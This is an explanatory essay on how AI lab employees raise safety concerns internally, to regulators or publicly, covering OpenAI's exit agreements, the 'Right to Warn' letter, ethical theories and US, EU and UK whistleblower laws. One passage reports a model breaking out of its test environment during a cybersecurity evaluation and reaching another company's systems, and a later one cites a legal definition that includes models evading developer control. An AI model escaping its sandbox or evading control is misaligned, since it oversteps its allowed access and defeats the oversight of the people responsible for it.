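# Internal escalation or going public: how AI lab employees should raise safety concerns

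## What does "internal first, public last" ask of an AI lab employee?

Graduated disclosure is the norm that employees who see a danger in their employer's work should raise it inside the company first, take it to an outside authority if that fails, and go to the public last. The norm entered the debate about artificial intelligence in 2024, when current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let them warn others about the systems they were building. The slogan "internal first, public last" summarizes the norm fairly but overstates what those employees were willing to accept.

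They worked at frontier AI companies, the few firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) named seven companies that were openly trying to build AI roughly as smart as a human: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the US Senate that people inside these companies took both the goal and its dangers far more seriously than outsiders realised.

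AI lab employees know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how a model behaved before release or how little time the testers had. For example, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods, security gaps would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

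An employee who learns of something like this can raise it in three ways. Internal escalation means raising it within the company, from a manager or safety team up to the board of directors. An external report goes to a regulator, an attorney general, a legislature or an independent expert body, but not to the public. Public disclosure means giving confidential information to the press or the public. A manager can sometimes delay a launch, and a board can overrule a chief executive. Regulators may have legal powers over the company, whereas an independent body may have only the expertise to judge whether the employee is right. A journalist has neither legal powers nor that expertise, but can make the concern harder to ignore by publicizing it.

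Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, so both a message to the board and a leak to a newspaper can count. Retaliation is harm an employer does to the insider in response, such as dismissal, loss of pay or shares, or something subtler.

An engineer who writes on social media that her employer rushes its safety tests has stated an opinion, but if she posts the test results, she has disclosed confidential information. People call both "going public," and the slogan covers both, but the reasons for making her try other routes first are much stronger for the test results.

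Two legal tests also come up repeatedly. "Reasonable belief" protects someone who reports a concern on good grounds, even if it proves mistaken. This matters a lot in AI because there are no agreed methods for assessing a model's risks (as Toner testified), and a well-informed engineer can easily be wrong. "Substantial and specific danger" protects warnings about a concrete, serious danger, even if no one has broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates this second test with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An employee who had foreseen this and told a government body might have no protection under a law that covers only reports of illegal conduct.

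### OpenAI's exit agreements

The 2024 dispute began over the right to criticise OpenAI. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the papers OpenAI gave departing staff contained a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Piper wrote, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper said this was likely worth millions of dollars.

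Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. Refusing left him free to say that he thought the company was behaving dangerously. He would still have been bound by any earlier confidentiality promises, so refusing protected his freedom to voice opinions more than any freedom to reveal company secrets.

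OpenAI backed down within a week. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a statement in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He apologised for the clause and said he had not known about it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement wording from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from their existing non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, according to a company statement quoted by Quartz.

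Vox soon obtained further documents that, according to Gizmodo's summary, were signed by Altman and other senior executives and used equity as leverage over former staff. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, but it makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept. The dispute came up again in April 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, declared to the court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew.

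If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo lost no vested equity, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign. The order of events also complicates the view that going public should be a last resort. The company changed its terms only after the press had described them, and a former employee who had signed could not confirm that the terms existed without breaking them.

### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

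On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's message to former staff, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was one of its organisers and Saunders signed it. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and a former DeepMind employee. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees, even though the company had just dropped its threat to equity. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

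The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but at the time had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except, in the letter's words, "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much because it focused on illegal activity, and many of the risks were unregulated. So the signatories asked companies to commit to four principles.

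Under principle 1, a company would neither make nor enforce an agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and it would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. This would rule out much of what OpenAI's exit papers did. But the only retaliation the principle mentions is financial, so a company could dismiss a critic and still comply with it as written.

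Principle 2 would commit the company to a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees could check for themselves that the process hides their identity, but the signatories did not specify how. They listed the three recipients with "and", and did not require employees to wait for the board's answer before contacting a regulator. The letter does not mention managers, whom employees normally approach first in internal escalation.

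Under the letter's Principle 3, on open criticism, the company would allow employees to raise risk-related concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation. The only condition is that trade secrets and other intellectual property are appropriately protected. An engineer who thinks her employer rushes its tests could say so publicly at once, without telling anyone inside the company, provided she reveals no protected information. The principle clearly differs from "internal first, public last" because it sets no order for raising concerns.

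The signatories accepted a set order for raising concerns only in principle 4. Under it, the company would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". In return, the signatories agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they wrote, employees should stay free to report their concerns to the public. So at a company without such a process, the letter sets no "internal first" rule, even for confidential material. Where the process exists, an employee can satisfy the rule by using it to go straight to a regulator.

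One sentence in principle 4 leaves room for a stricter reading. The signatories accepted that "concerns" should go through the process initially, and they did not write "confidential concerns". A company might argue that even plain criticism must therefore pass through its channel first. I(t)

 would be a weak argument. The sentence follows with a "therefore" from the promise not to release confidential information unnecessarily, and the broad reading would cancel the freedom in principle 3.

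A bigger difficulty is that the signatories did not settle who decides whether a process is "adequate", or how long an employee must wait before treating it as failed. If the company decides, it can open a hotline and declare the condition met. Leaving the decision to each employee would restrain only those already willing to hold back. The signatories also did not explain how to tell a trade secret, which principle 3 protects, from the risk-related confidential information that principle 4 would sometimes let an employee publish, even though the results of a failed safety test could be both.

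Some readers found the letter's supporting evidence thin. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements may have forbidden them to say more. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, because such agreements would keep signatories vague whether or not they had damning evidence. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

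### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned four former insiders. Saunders and Toner came from OpenAI. Margaret Mitchell had founded an AI ethics team at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

Saunders attached the "Right to Warn" letter to his written testimony. He himself asked that senators who wanted insiders to talk to them make it "safe and easy", with a clear point of contact and legal protection. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records his answers under questioning. After describing OpenAI's exit agreement, he said that an employee in that position wants to reach someone who understands the issue and has some ability to act on it, but that it is very unclear which parts of government have expertise in which problems. He wanted protection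 to apply when an employee suspects a harm or risk to society, even if they don't suspect a crime.

Toner traced the problem to the lack of regulation. Many worrying practices in the industry were legal, so a potential whistleblower had to guess whether an existing law covered the concern, for example whether it was enough of a financial matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* recounts how Frances Haugen took that route at Facebook. Her worries were about hate speech, misinformation and children, but she used the SEC's protections by claiming that the company had misled investors. An engineer worried about an unreleased model may have no such claim. Toner therefore asked in her written testimony for clear legal channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower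 law does not cover.

She also wrote that her time on the board, the last step in internal escalation, had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Senator Josh Hawley quoted her earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner elaborated only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. If her account is right, a board that receives an employee's warning may lack the facts to judge it.

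Mitchell spoke mostly about how alone an employee is. She had taught herself the difference between whistleblowing and breaking a confidentiality agreement, because nobody at work explained it. She suggested that companies cover this when they train new staff, and that employees have an agency they can call with a hypothetical question before deciding anything. Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony*, asked for stronger protection and more resources for "responsible disclosure to a government-supported party", and compared this with the SEC's role in finance. She doubted that legal protection alone would do much. Most US employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Mitchell thought it trivial for a company to retaliate and call it something else. As far as she could understand as a layperson, this made existing protections "virtually meaningless".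 Retaliation is indeed hard to prove when an employer doesn't have to give a reason for a dismissal.

None of the three proposed that employees must complete one step before taking the next. Their more basic worry was whether there was anyone outside the company who was competent and safe to approach. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by an observer who attended, also reports a call for clarity about whom employees can talk to, inside and outside the company. The witnesses' wider proposals, including third-party testing, transparency rules, audits, liability and research funding, would change what companies must reveal whether or not any employee speaks up.

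Harris told the hearing that an acquaintance avoided teams like his because success meant that nothing happened, which is hard to show in a performance review. He also argued that voluntary self-regulation does not work, since a less responsible competitor moves in when one company holds back. He offered no view on reporting routes. His argument about self-regulation applies fairly directly to the "Right to Warn" letter, though he did not make that connection himself. All four of the letter's principles are promises that a company would make voluntarily, and the signatories named no one who could enforce them.

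## Why report inside the company first, and when does that duty end?

The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted a set order for disclosing confidential material but barely argued for it. Business ethicists have debated that order since around 1980, mostly in cases involving cars, spacecraft and fraud. Their reasons for reporting inside the company first are good when an employee holds confidential facts and someone above her might still act on them, but little of the duty remains if either condition is missing.

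### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George set out the standard account in 1981, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another car hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. An engineer may go public about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors about her concerns; and
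3. having got no satisfaction from them, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

If these three conditions hold, she may go public but doesn't have to. De George thought she had a duty to go public only if she also had documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she was right, and strong evidence that going public would prevent the harm.

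An AI lab employee will rarely meet those two extra conditions. There is no agreed way to measure a model's risks, so impartial observers could interpret the same test results differently. She can also seldom know what a company will do after a news story. Under De George's account, then, most lab employees have at most a permission to go public, and the third condition determines when they have it.

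That condition is harsh if taken literally, because an employee whose board next meets after the launch would have to wait even if the launch is the danger. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a page from an engineering ethics course, has a softer version, in which she can stop before the last internal step if going further would put other people or herself at too much risk. This seems clearly better, though she has to judge for herself how much risk is reasonable.

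### Loyalty, complicity and last resorts

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1980) described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within the organisation they work for. She thought that such an alarm combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation, and that each brings its own obligations. Whistleblowers have to get the facts right because they are dissenting, try quieter routes first because they are breaking with colleagues, and treat the people they accuse fairly, which includes being honest with themselves about their motives. Bok allowed them to skip the internal route when it doesn't fit the problem, when there is no time, or when the institution would silence them. Hersh (2022), in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, reports Bok's warning that "open door" policies can become traps if the people in charge planned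 the abuse.

According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 9 summary*, Ronald Duska rejected the argument from loyalty, arguing that a company is not the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. Even if he is right, Bok's points about accuracy and fairness still hold.

Michael Davis thought De George had misidentified the source of the duty. In De George's account, the employee speaks up to prevent harm, much as a bystander helps a stranger. Davis pointed out that whistleblowers often suffer far more than anyone would ask a bystander to, that some expose wrongs that do no harm of the kind De George had in mind, and that they often prevent nothing. The engineer Roger Boisjoly, for example, testified about the space shuttle Challenger after its crew had died. Under Davis's complicity theory, an employee must publicly reveal what she knows when she believes, correctly and with good reason,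 that her organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she does.

Davis set no separate requirement to exhaust internal channels. But if an employee could stop the wrong by telling her manager, she wouldn't become complicit by not going public, so internal escalation still matters where it is likely to work. De George's defenders reply that Davis misread both the standard account and the famous cases. A more practical problem for AI labs is that Davis's theory fits the researcher who trained a dangerous model much better than a colleague on another team who learned of it by accident, even though the colleague's warning could be just as valuable.

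In *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, Boot (2019) argues that people who leak classified government documents should have a full legal defence if the disclosure served the public interest, came as a last resort, and did as little harm as possible. To meet the last-resort condition, a leaker must go first to the organisation and then to an independent oversight body. She may skip these steps if she reasonably believes that they would be in vain or would lead to reprisals or destroyed evidence, or if the information concerns an imminent threat to life, health, safety or the environment. Someone who departs from this order without such a reason could still get a lighter sentence.

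Boot writes about people who leak state secrets. They override elected officials, who have a democratic mandate to decide what stays secret. AI executives have no such mandate, so this argument for restraint doesn't apply to their employees, though the danger of a harmful or mistaken leak still does.

Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, distinguish views that treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience from views that treat it as an ordinary duty of people who answer for what their organisation does. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, they argue that the duty belongs to an organisation's regular practices of accountability, and that nobody has a duty to blow the whistle as a lone dissenter, although doing so can be praiseworthy. Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, replies to related work by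 Ceva and Ferretti and argues that disclosure should remain a last resort. At an AI lab, the first position seems right about internal reports and the second about going public. A tester is doing her job when she sends a bad result to the safety team, but she needs a special justification to send it to a newspaper.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for starting inside the company doesn't depend on which of these theories is correct. It has four premises:

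1. The insider may be wrong, and her colleagues often hold the facts that would correct her.
2. The company can usually act fastest.
3. Disclosing confidential information breaks a promise and can itself do harm.
4. Of the routes that are likely to work, she should take the least harmful first.

An employee should start with internal escalation if it is likely to work, because it is usually the least harmful route. That reason doesn't apply when internal escalation isn't likely to work.

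A tester who sees a model help with a cyberattack may not know that she had an old version, or that another team has since fixed the problem. Boot notes that an internal investigation can establish whether the information is authentic and whether it shows any wrongdoing. But the managers who have the missing facts may also badly want the launch. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* describes how Boisjoly knew of the risk to Challenger's crew but could not get his employer, Thiokol, to act on it. When he spoke publicly after the disaster, Thiokol eventually put him on permanent leave.

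An employee whose manager has a conflict of interest can take her concern to the board. If the board is conflicted too, she still needs someone competent to check her claim. That person could work elsewhere, but few outsiders can run tests on an unreleased model. The argument for reporting internally first is therefore stronger at an AI lab than at a bank, where an outside accountant can read the books.

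The second premise is that a company can act faster than a regulator. Executives can delay a launch within hours if they want to, while a regulator has to establish the facts first. But executives may not want to. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) describes how Jeff Morris found that financial planners at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia were giving elderly and vulnerable customers harmful advice. Morris spent five years pressing the bank and the financial regulator to act. He went to the media in 2013, after which the bank fired planners and a royal commission followed.

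Even ordinary cases take weeks. NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines, gives a median of 51 days to close a case at European organisations in 2025 in its *Regional data whistleblowing statistics*. In the Asia-Pacific region, 24.5% of substantiated reports led to no action. An employee who reports internally first should therefore decide at the start how long she will wait, based on when the harm would occur.

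The promise in the third premise is usually reasonable, because companies have legitimate secrets. Novakovic argues that even someone who is justified in breaking a promise may still owe something, such as an apology. The harm a disclosure could do probably matters more than the broken promise. Leaked security details can help thieves, a leaked account of a dangerous capability can show others how to use it, and leaked research results can push competitors to move faster. But companies also extract promises that carry little moral weight, as OpenAI's exit agreements show, and a promise to hide a serious danger from the people it threatens should not count for much.

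Internal escalation can also harm the person who reports, however, and that harm has to be counted with the others. Once an engineer has told her manager about a failed test, she is the obvious suspect if a journalist later hears of it, and the company can cut off her access before she has gathered evidence. This risk is a good reason to use an anonymous channel, if the company has one that works, and to keep a dated record of the concern without removing confidential files.

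The fourth premise assumes that she has several routes to choose from. In AI, there may be no law against what worries her and no regulator with authority over it, which leaves the company and the public. Public disclosure is then more likely to be the only route with any chance of working, but it is no safer. She would still have reason to look for a legislator or an independent expert first, and to disclose no more than is necessary to warn people.

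### What happened to whistleblowers in other industries

The best evidence that internal reports help comes from Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They analysed nearly two million reports made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

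Stubben and Welch summarized an earlier draft in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A one standard deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements. These are correlations, and good management could explain both the greater hotline use and the better legal outcomes, since companies with weaker governance also used their hotlines less.

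Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied people for whom the internal route had mostly failed. They read lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered. Of roughly 1,660 employees who sued, 897 (just over half) had reported the problem internally first. Dey and colleagues counted only cases where the lawsuit said this unambiguously, so the true share may be higher. They also cite an earlier, smaller study in which nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally.

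Those 897 employees said companies ignored the concern in 60% of cases, tried to cover it up in 10% and opened an investigation in 6%. Companies fired 37% of them and harassed 16%, and only about 20% reported no retaliation. These figures come from the whistleblowers' own court papers, and fewer than 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so some of the complaints were probably weak. More importantly, an employee whose manager fixed the problem had no reason to sue and isn't in the data, so we can't use the 6% to estimate how often companies investigate internal reports.

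The same selection problem affects the best-known retaliation figure. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Employees were first in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 7%. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. But Dey and colleagues point out that this group had only 17 people, so 82% means 14 people. Dyck and colleagues did not measure how many had reported internally first.

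The rate of retaliation is much lower in surveys of ordinary workers. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, which the CFA Institute summarises, 65% of US workers who saw wrongdoing reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they suffered retaliation. Much of what they reported was presumably minor. An AI lab employee who tries to stop a major launch is probably somewhere between the two groups, but nobody has the data to say where.

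Dey and colleagues studied three appeals-court rulings that made False Claims Act suits more lucrative in some parts of the United States. Courts there received 6.9% more suits, but the share of employees who had reported internally first did not fall. If lab employees behave similarly, giving them an outside channel would not stop them from using the internal one.

AI labs differ in several ways. Fraud is illegal and leaves records, while a lab employee may be worried about lawful conduct and a harm that hasn't happened. Only 8.1% of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied were about safety, and those concerned workplace safety. Fines and lawsuits are a poor measure of whether a company has dealt with a danger that no law covers. A hotline may keep a complainant anonymous among thousands of retail workers, but not among the four people who ran a particular test. Dey and colleagues estimated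 that a whistleblower could expect an average of about $140,000 from a suit, counting both successes and failures, against a lasting income loss of about $6,500 a year. A lab employee with a safety concern may have no such payout to expect and far more to lose in company shares.

Many insiders go to their employer first without a rule telling them to, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI labs. A strict rule would change little for these insiders, but the company could use it against anyone who skipped a step.

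### Three invented cases

Suppose a tester finds that a model gives real help with a serious cyberattack in 4 of 50 attempts. The company will release the model in ten days, but its internal review takes thirty days. Under De George's original wording, she hasn't exhausted her internal channels until the review ends, twenty days after the release. She could report outside the company sooner under either TU Delft's softer wording or Boot's exception for imminent threats.

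She should still start inside, because telling the launch team and the safety team takes an hour and a colleague can rerun the test in a day or two. She should ask for a decision on the release without waiting for the full review. If she has no credible answer after, say, three days, she should go to the board and to an outside authority at the same time. How far she may go after that depends partly on whether the company can undo the release. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once they have been published.

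Suppose an engineer discovers a flaw that would let outsiders steal the model. She reports it, and the company does nothing for two months. She then goes to the board, which also does nothing. De George's three conditions for permission now hold, so she may tell the press, but a detailed article would still show thieves how to steal the model. Boot's requirement to minimise harm handles this case much better. Under it, she should take the details to an authority that can keep them secret and press the company to fix the flaw. If no such authority exists, she might say publicly that the company has neglected a serious security problem, without saying what it is. Even that could help thieves find the flaw, so the case for confidentiality remains strong long after internal reporting has failed.

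The third employee has read the company's published plans and thinks that building such powerful systems at this speed is reckless. His criticism would not break a confidentiality promise or help a thief. His colleagues might correct him, but so might anyone else who has read the plans. The company is also unlikely to act quickly on his concern, because its leaders chose this course knowingly. Under the argument for reporting internally first, he has almost no reason to wait, so he can publish his criticism today.

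Even he owes colleagues the fairness that Bok asked for if he names them and accuses them of bad faith. He should also say plainly that his alarm doesn't rest on something he has seen at work, because readers may assume that an insider's does.

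## What do laws, bills and company policies protect at each step?

A safety tester in San Francisco who reports a failed test to her manager or the state attorney general has some legal protection, depending on her exact job and how serious the danger is. If she reports the same test to a newspaper, neither California's AI law nor the main bill in Congress would protect her. EU and British law protect some disclosures to the press, under conditions fairly close to those the ethicists proposed.

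The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. California's AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and adds to an older state rule, Labor Code section 1102.5. New York relies on section 740 of its Labor Law. The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025. The EU has a Whistleblower Directive from 2019, and the UK added its rules to the Employment Rights Act in 1998.

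| Law | Who | Which concerns | Inside first? | Press? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who manage the risk of serious AI incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | No | No | Court order, legal fees |
| Section 1102.5 (California) | Employees | Breach of any law | No | No | Damages, penalty up to $10,000 |
| Section 740 (New York) | Employees and contractors | Breach of law, or substantial and specific danger | Yes, with exceptions | No | Reinstatement, back pay |
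| S. 1792 (federal bill) | Employees and contractors | Breach of federal law, neglected danger, security flaw | No | No | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| EU directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | No | On conditions | Set by each country |
| UK rules | Workers | Breach of law, danger to health or safety | No | On conditions | Compensation without a cap |

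### Reporting inside the company

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a danger to certain people, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The term covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. That includes a tester, but probably not an engineer who writes training software and happens to find a security hole. The bill doesn't protect independent contractors.

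*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees their rights, which nobody had done for Mitchell at Google. The law's text partly addresses the complaint about eligibility, because employees outside its definition can still report breaches of SB 53 under section 1102.5, although that section doesn't help them if the danger breaks no law.

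The threshold for danger is high. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

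- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The tester whose model gave real help with a cyberattack in 4 of 50 attempts may fail this test, even if the attack could cost billions. This is because a person was directing the model, and expert help to a person counts only when it concerns those weapons.

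She may also be able to use another part of SB 53, which protects reports that the company has broken the act itself. The act requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish. If her company's framework requires a full review before each launch, and the company plans to launch twenty days before the review ends, she can report that without estimating casualties. This route is probably more useful in practice, since a broken commitment is much easier to document than a future disaster. Sayidali and colleagues overlook it when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

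Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must update the person who reports every month on the investigation and share the reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. This is better than a hotline that nobody answers, but it is slow, and the tester's model could be out for weeks before she gets her first update. The legislature also did not require companies to send anything to a regulator or an independent expert, which the letter's second principle would require.

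Protection also depends on which colleague an employee tells. SB 53 protects a report to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Under the U.S. Senate bill, she would only need to reasonably believe that the colleague had that authority. EU rules place more responsibility on the company, requiring a firm with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months.

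### Reporting to an authority

Outside the company, SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Under the same law, California's Office of Emergency Services must take reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but it is not on the list of protected recipients. An employee who reports a danger there instead of to the attorney general would have to rely on section 1102.5, which protects her only if she reasonably believes someone broke a law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* treats that limit as the most important gap in section 1102.5.

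New York law comes closest to requiring employees to raise concerns internally first. Section 740 protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if her employer has broken no law. But before she goes to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and won't act.

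In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged anyone with inside knowledge of an AI company to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal, anonymously if they liked, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). A worker who does so without first telling a supervisor, and who doesn't fit an exception, could lose section 740's protection if the company later identifies and dismisses her. But more of what she might report will be illegal from 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act begins to require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

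S. 1792 would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general and members of Congress, without requiring employees to report internally first. It would cover violations of federal law connected with AI, substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, and security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art model. The engineer who found such a flaw would therefore be protected without having to show that anyone would die.

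Congress took that last standard from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how bad it would be. A general fear that AI will one day escape human control would probably fail, but a repeatable test on a model due out in ten days would have a much better chance. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill is better than SB 53 because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosure while still guarding employers' legitimate interests.

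However, the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete the quoted words, which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. Under the current wording, an employee would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, and the company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence.

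The wording could also accidentally create an "internal first" rule. If an employee has told nobody at the company, the company's lawyers can argue that it had nothing to respond to. She could answer that her managers already knew, or that she reasonably believed they had failed to respond, but she shouldn't have to win that argument to keep her job.

Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill covers only violations of federal law, although states have written most of the new AI rules. A researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 to a member of Congress would not be protected on the basis of that breach alone.

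None of this is law yet. S. 1792 went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them. The Congressional Record (2026) lists an amendment from the two senators, SA 6115, on 24 June as one that would "lie on the table", meaning senators could call it up later but had not adopted it.

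On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill that the full House had passed with a Senate committee's version, so the full Senate had apparently not yet passed its own. There is no sign that the whistleblower text had become law by early December.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a broader draft dated 2 June, has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers and a separate part headed "Federalization and Federal Resources". SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a national act could remove some of California's protections as well as add new ones.

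The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets employees go straight to an authority, although governments are supposed to encourage internal reporting where it would work and carry no risk of retaliation. The AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The directive covers a danger only if it involves a breach of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to secure those models against theft, so a company that ignores a serious danger will often be breaking the Act.

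British law protects workers, including those at Google DeepMind in London, who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. To be protected when reporting to their employer, workers need only reasonably believe that the information tends to show such a danger or another wrong listed in the law, and that reporting it is in the public interest. When reporting to an official regulator, they must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that regulator's remit.

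### Telling the press

None of the American measures in the table protects an AI employee who gives confidential information to a reporter. Gitau and colleagues argue that this leaves her to choose between official channels that may have failed and the loss of all protection. They would have Congress protect a public disclosure in any of these cases:

- she has already reported inside or outside the company, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
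- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- she reasonably believes that the other channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or hidden evidence.

Disclosures of classified information would not qualify. Boot's conditions are similar but also require the leaker to do as little harm as possible.

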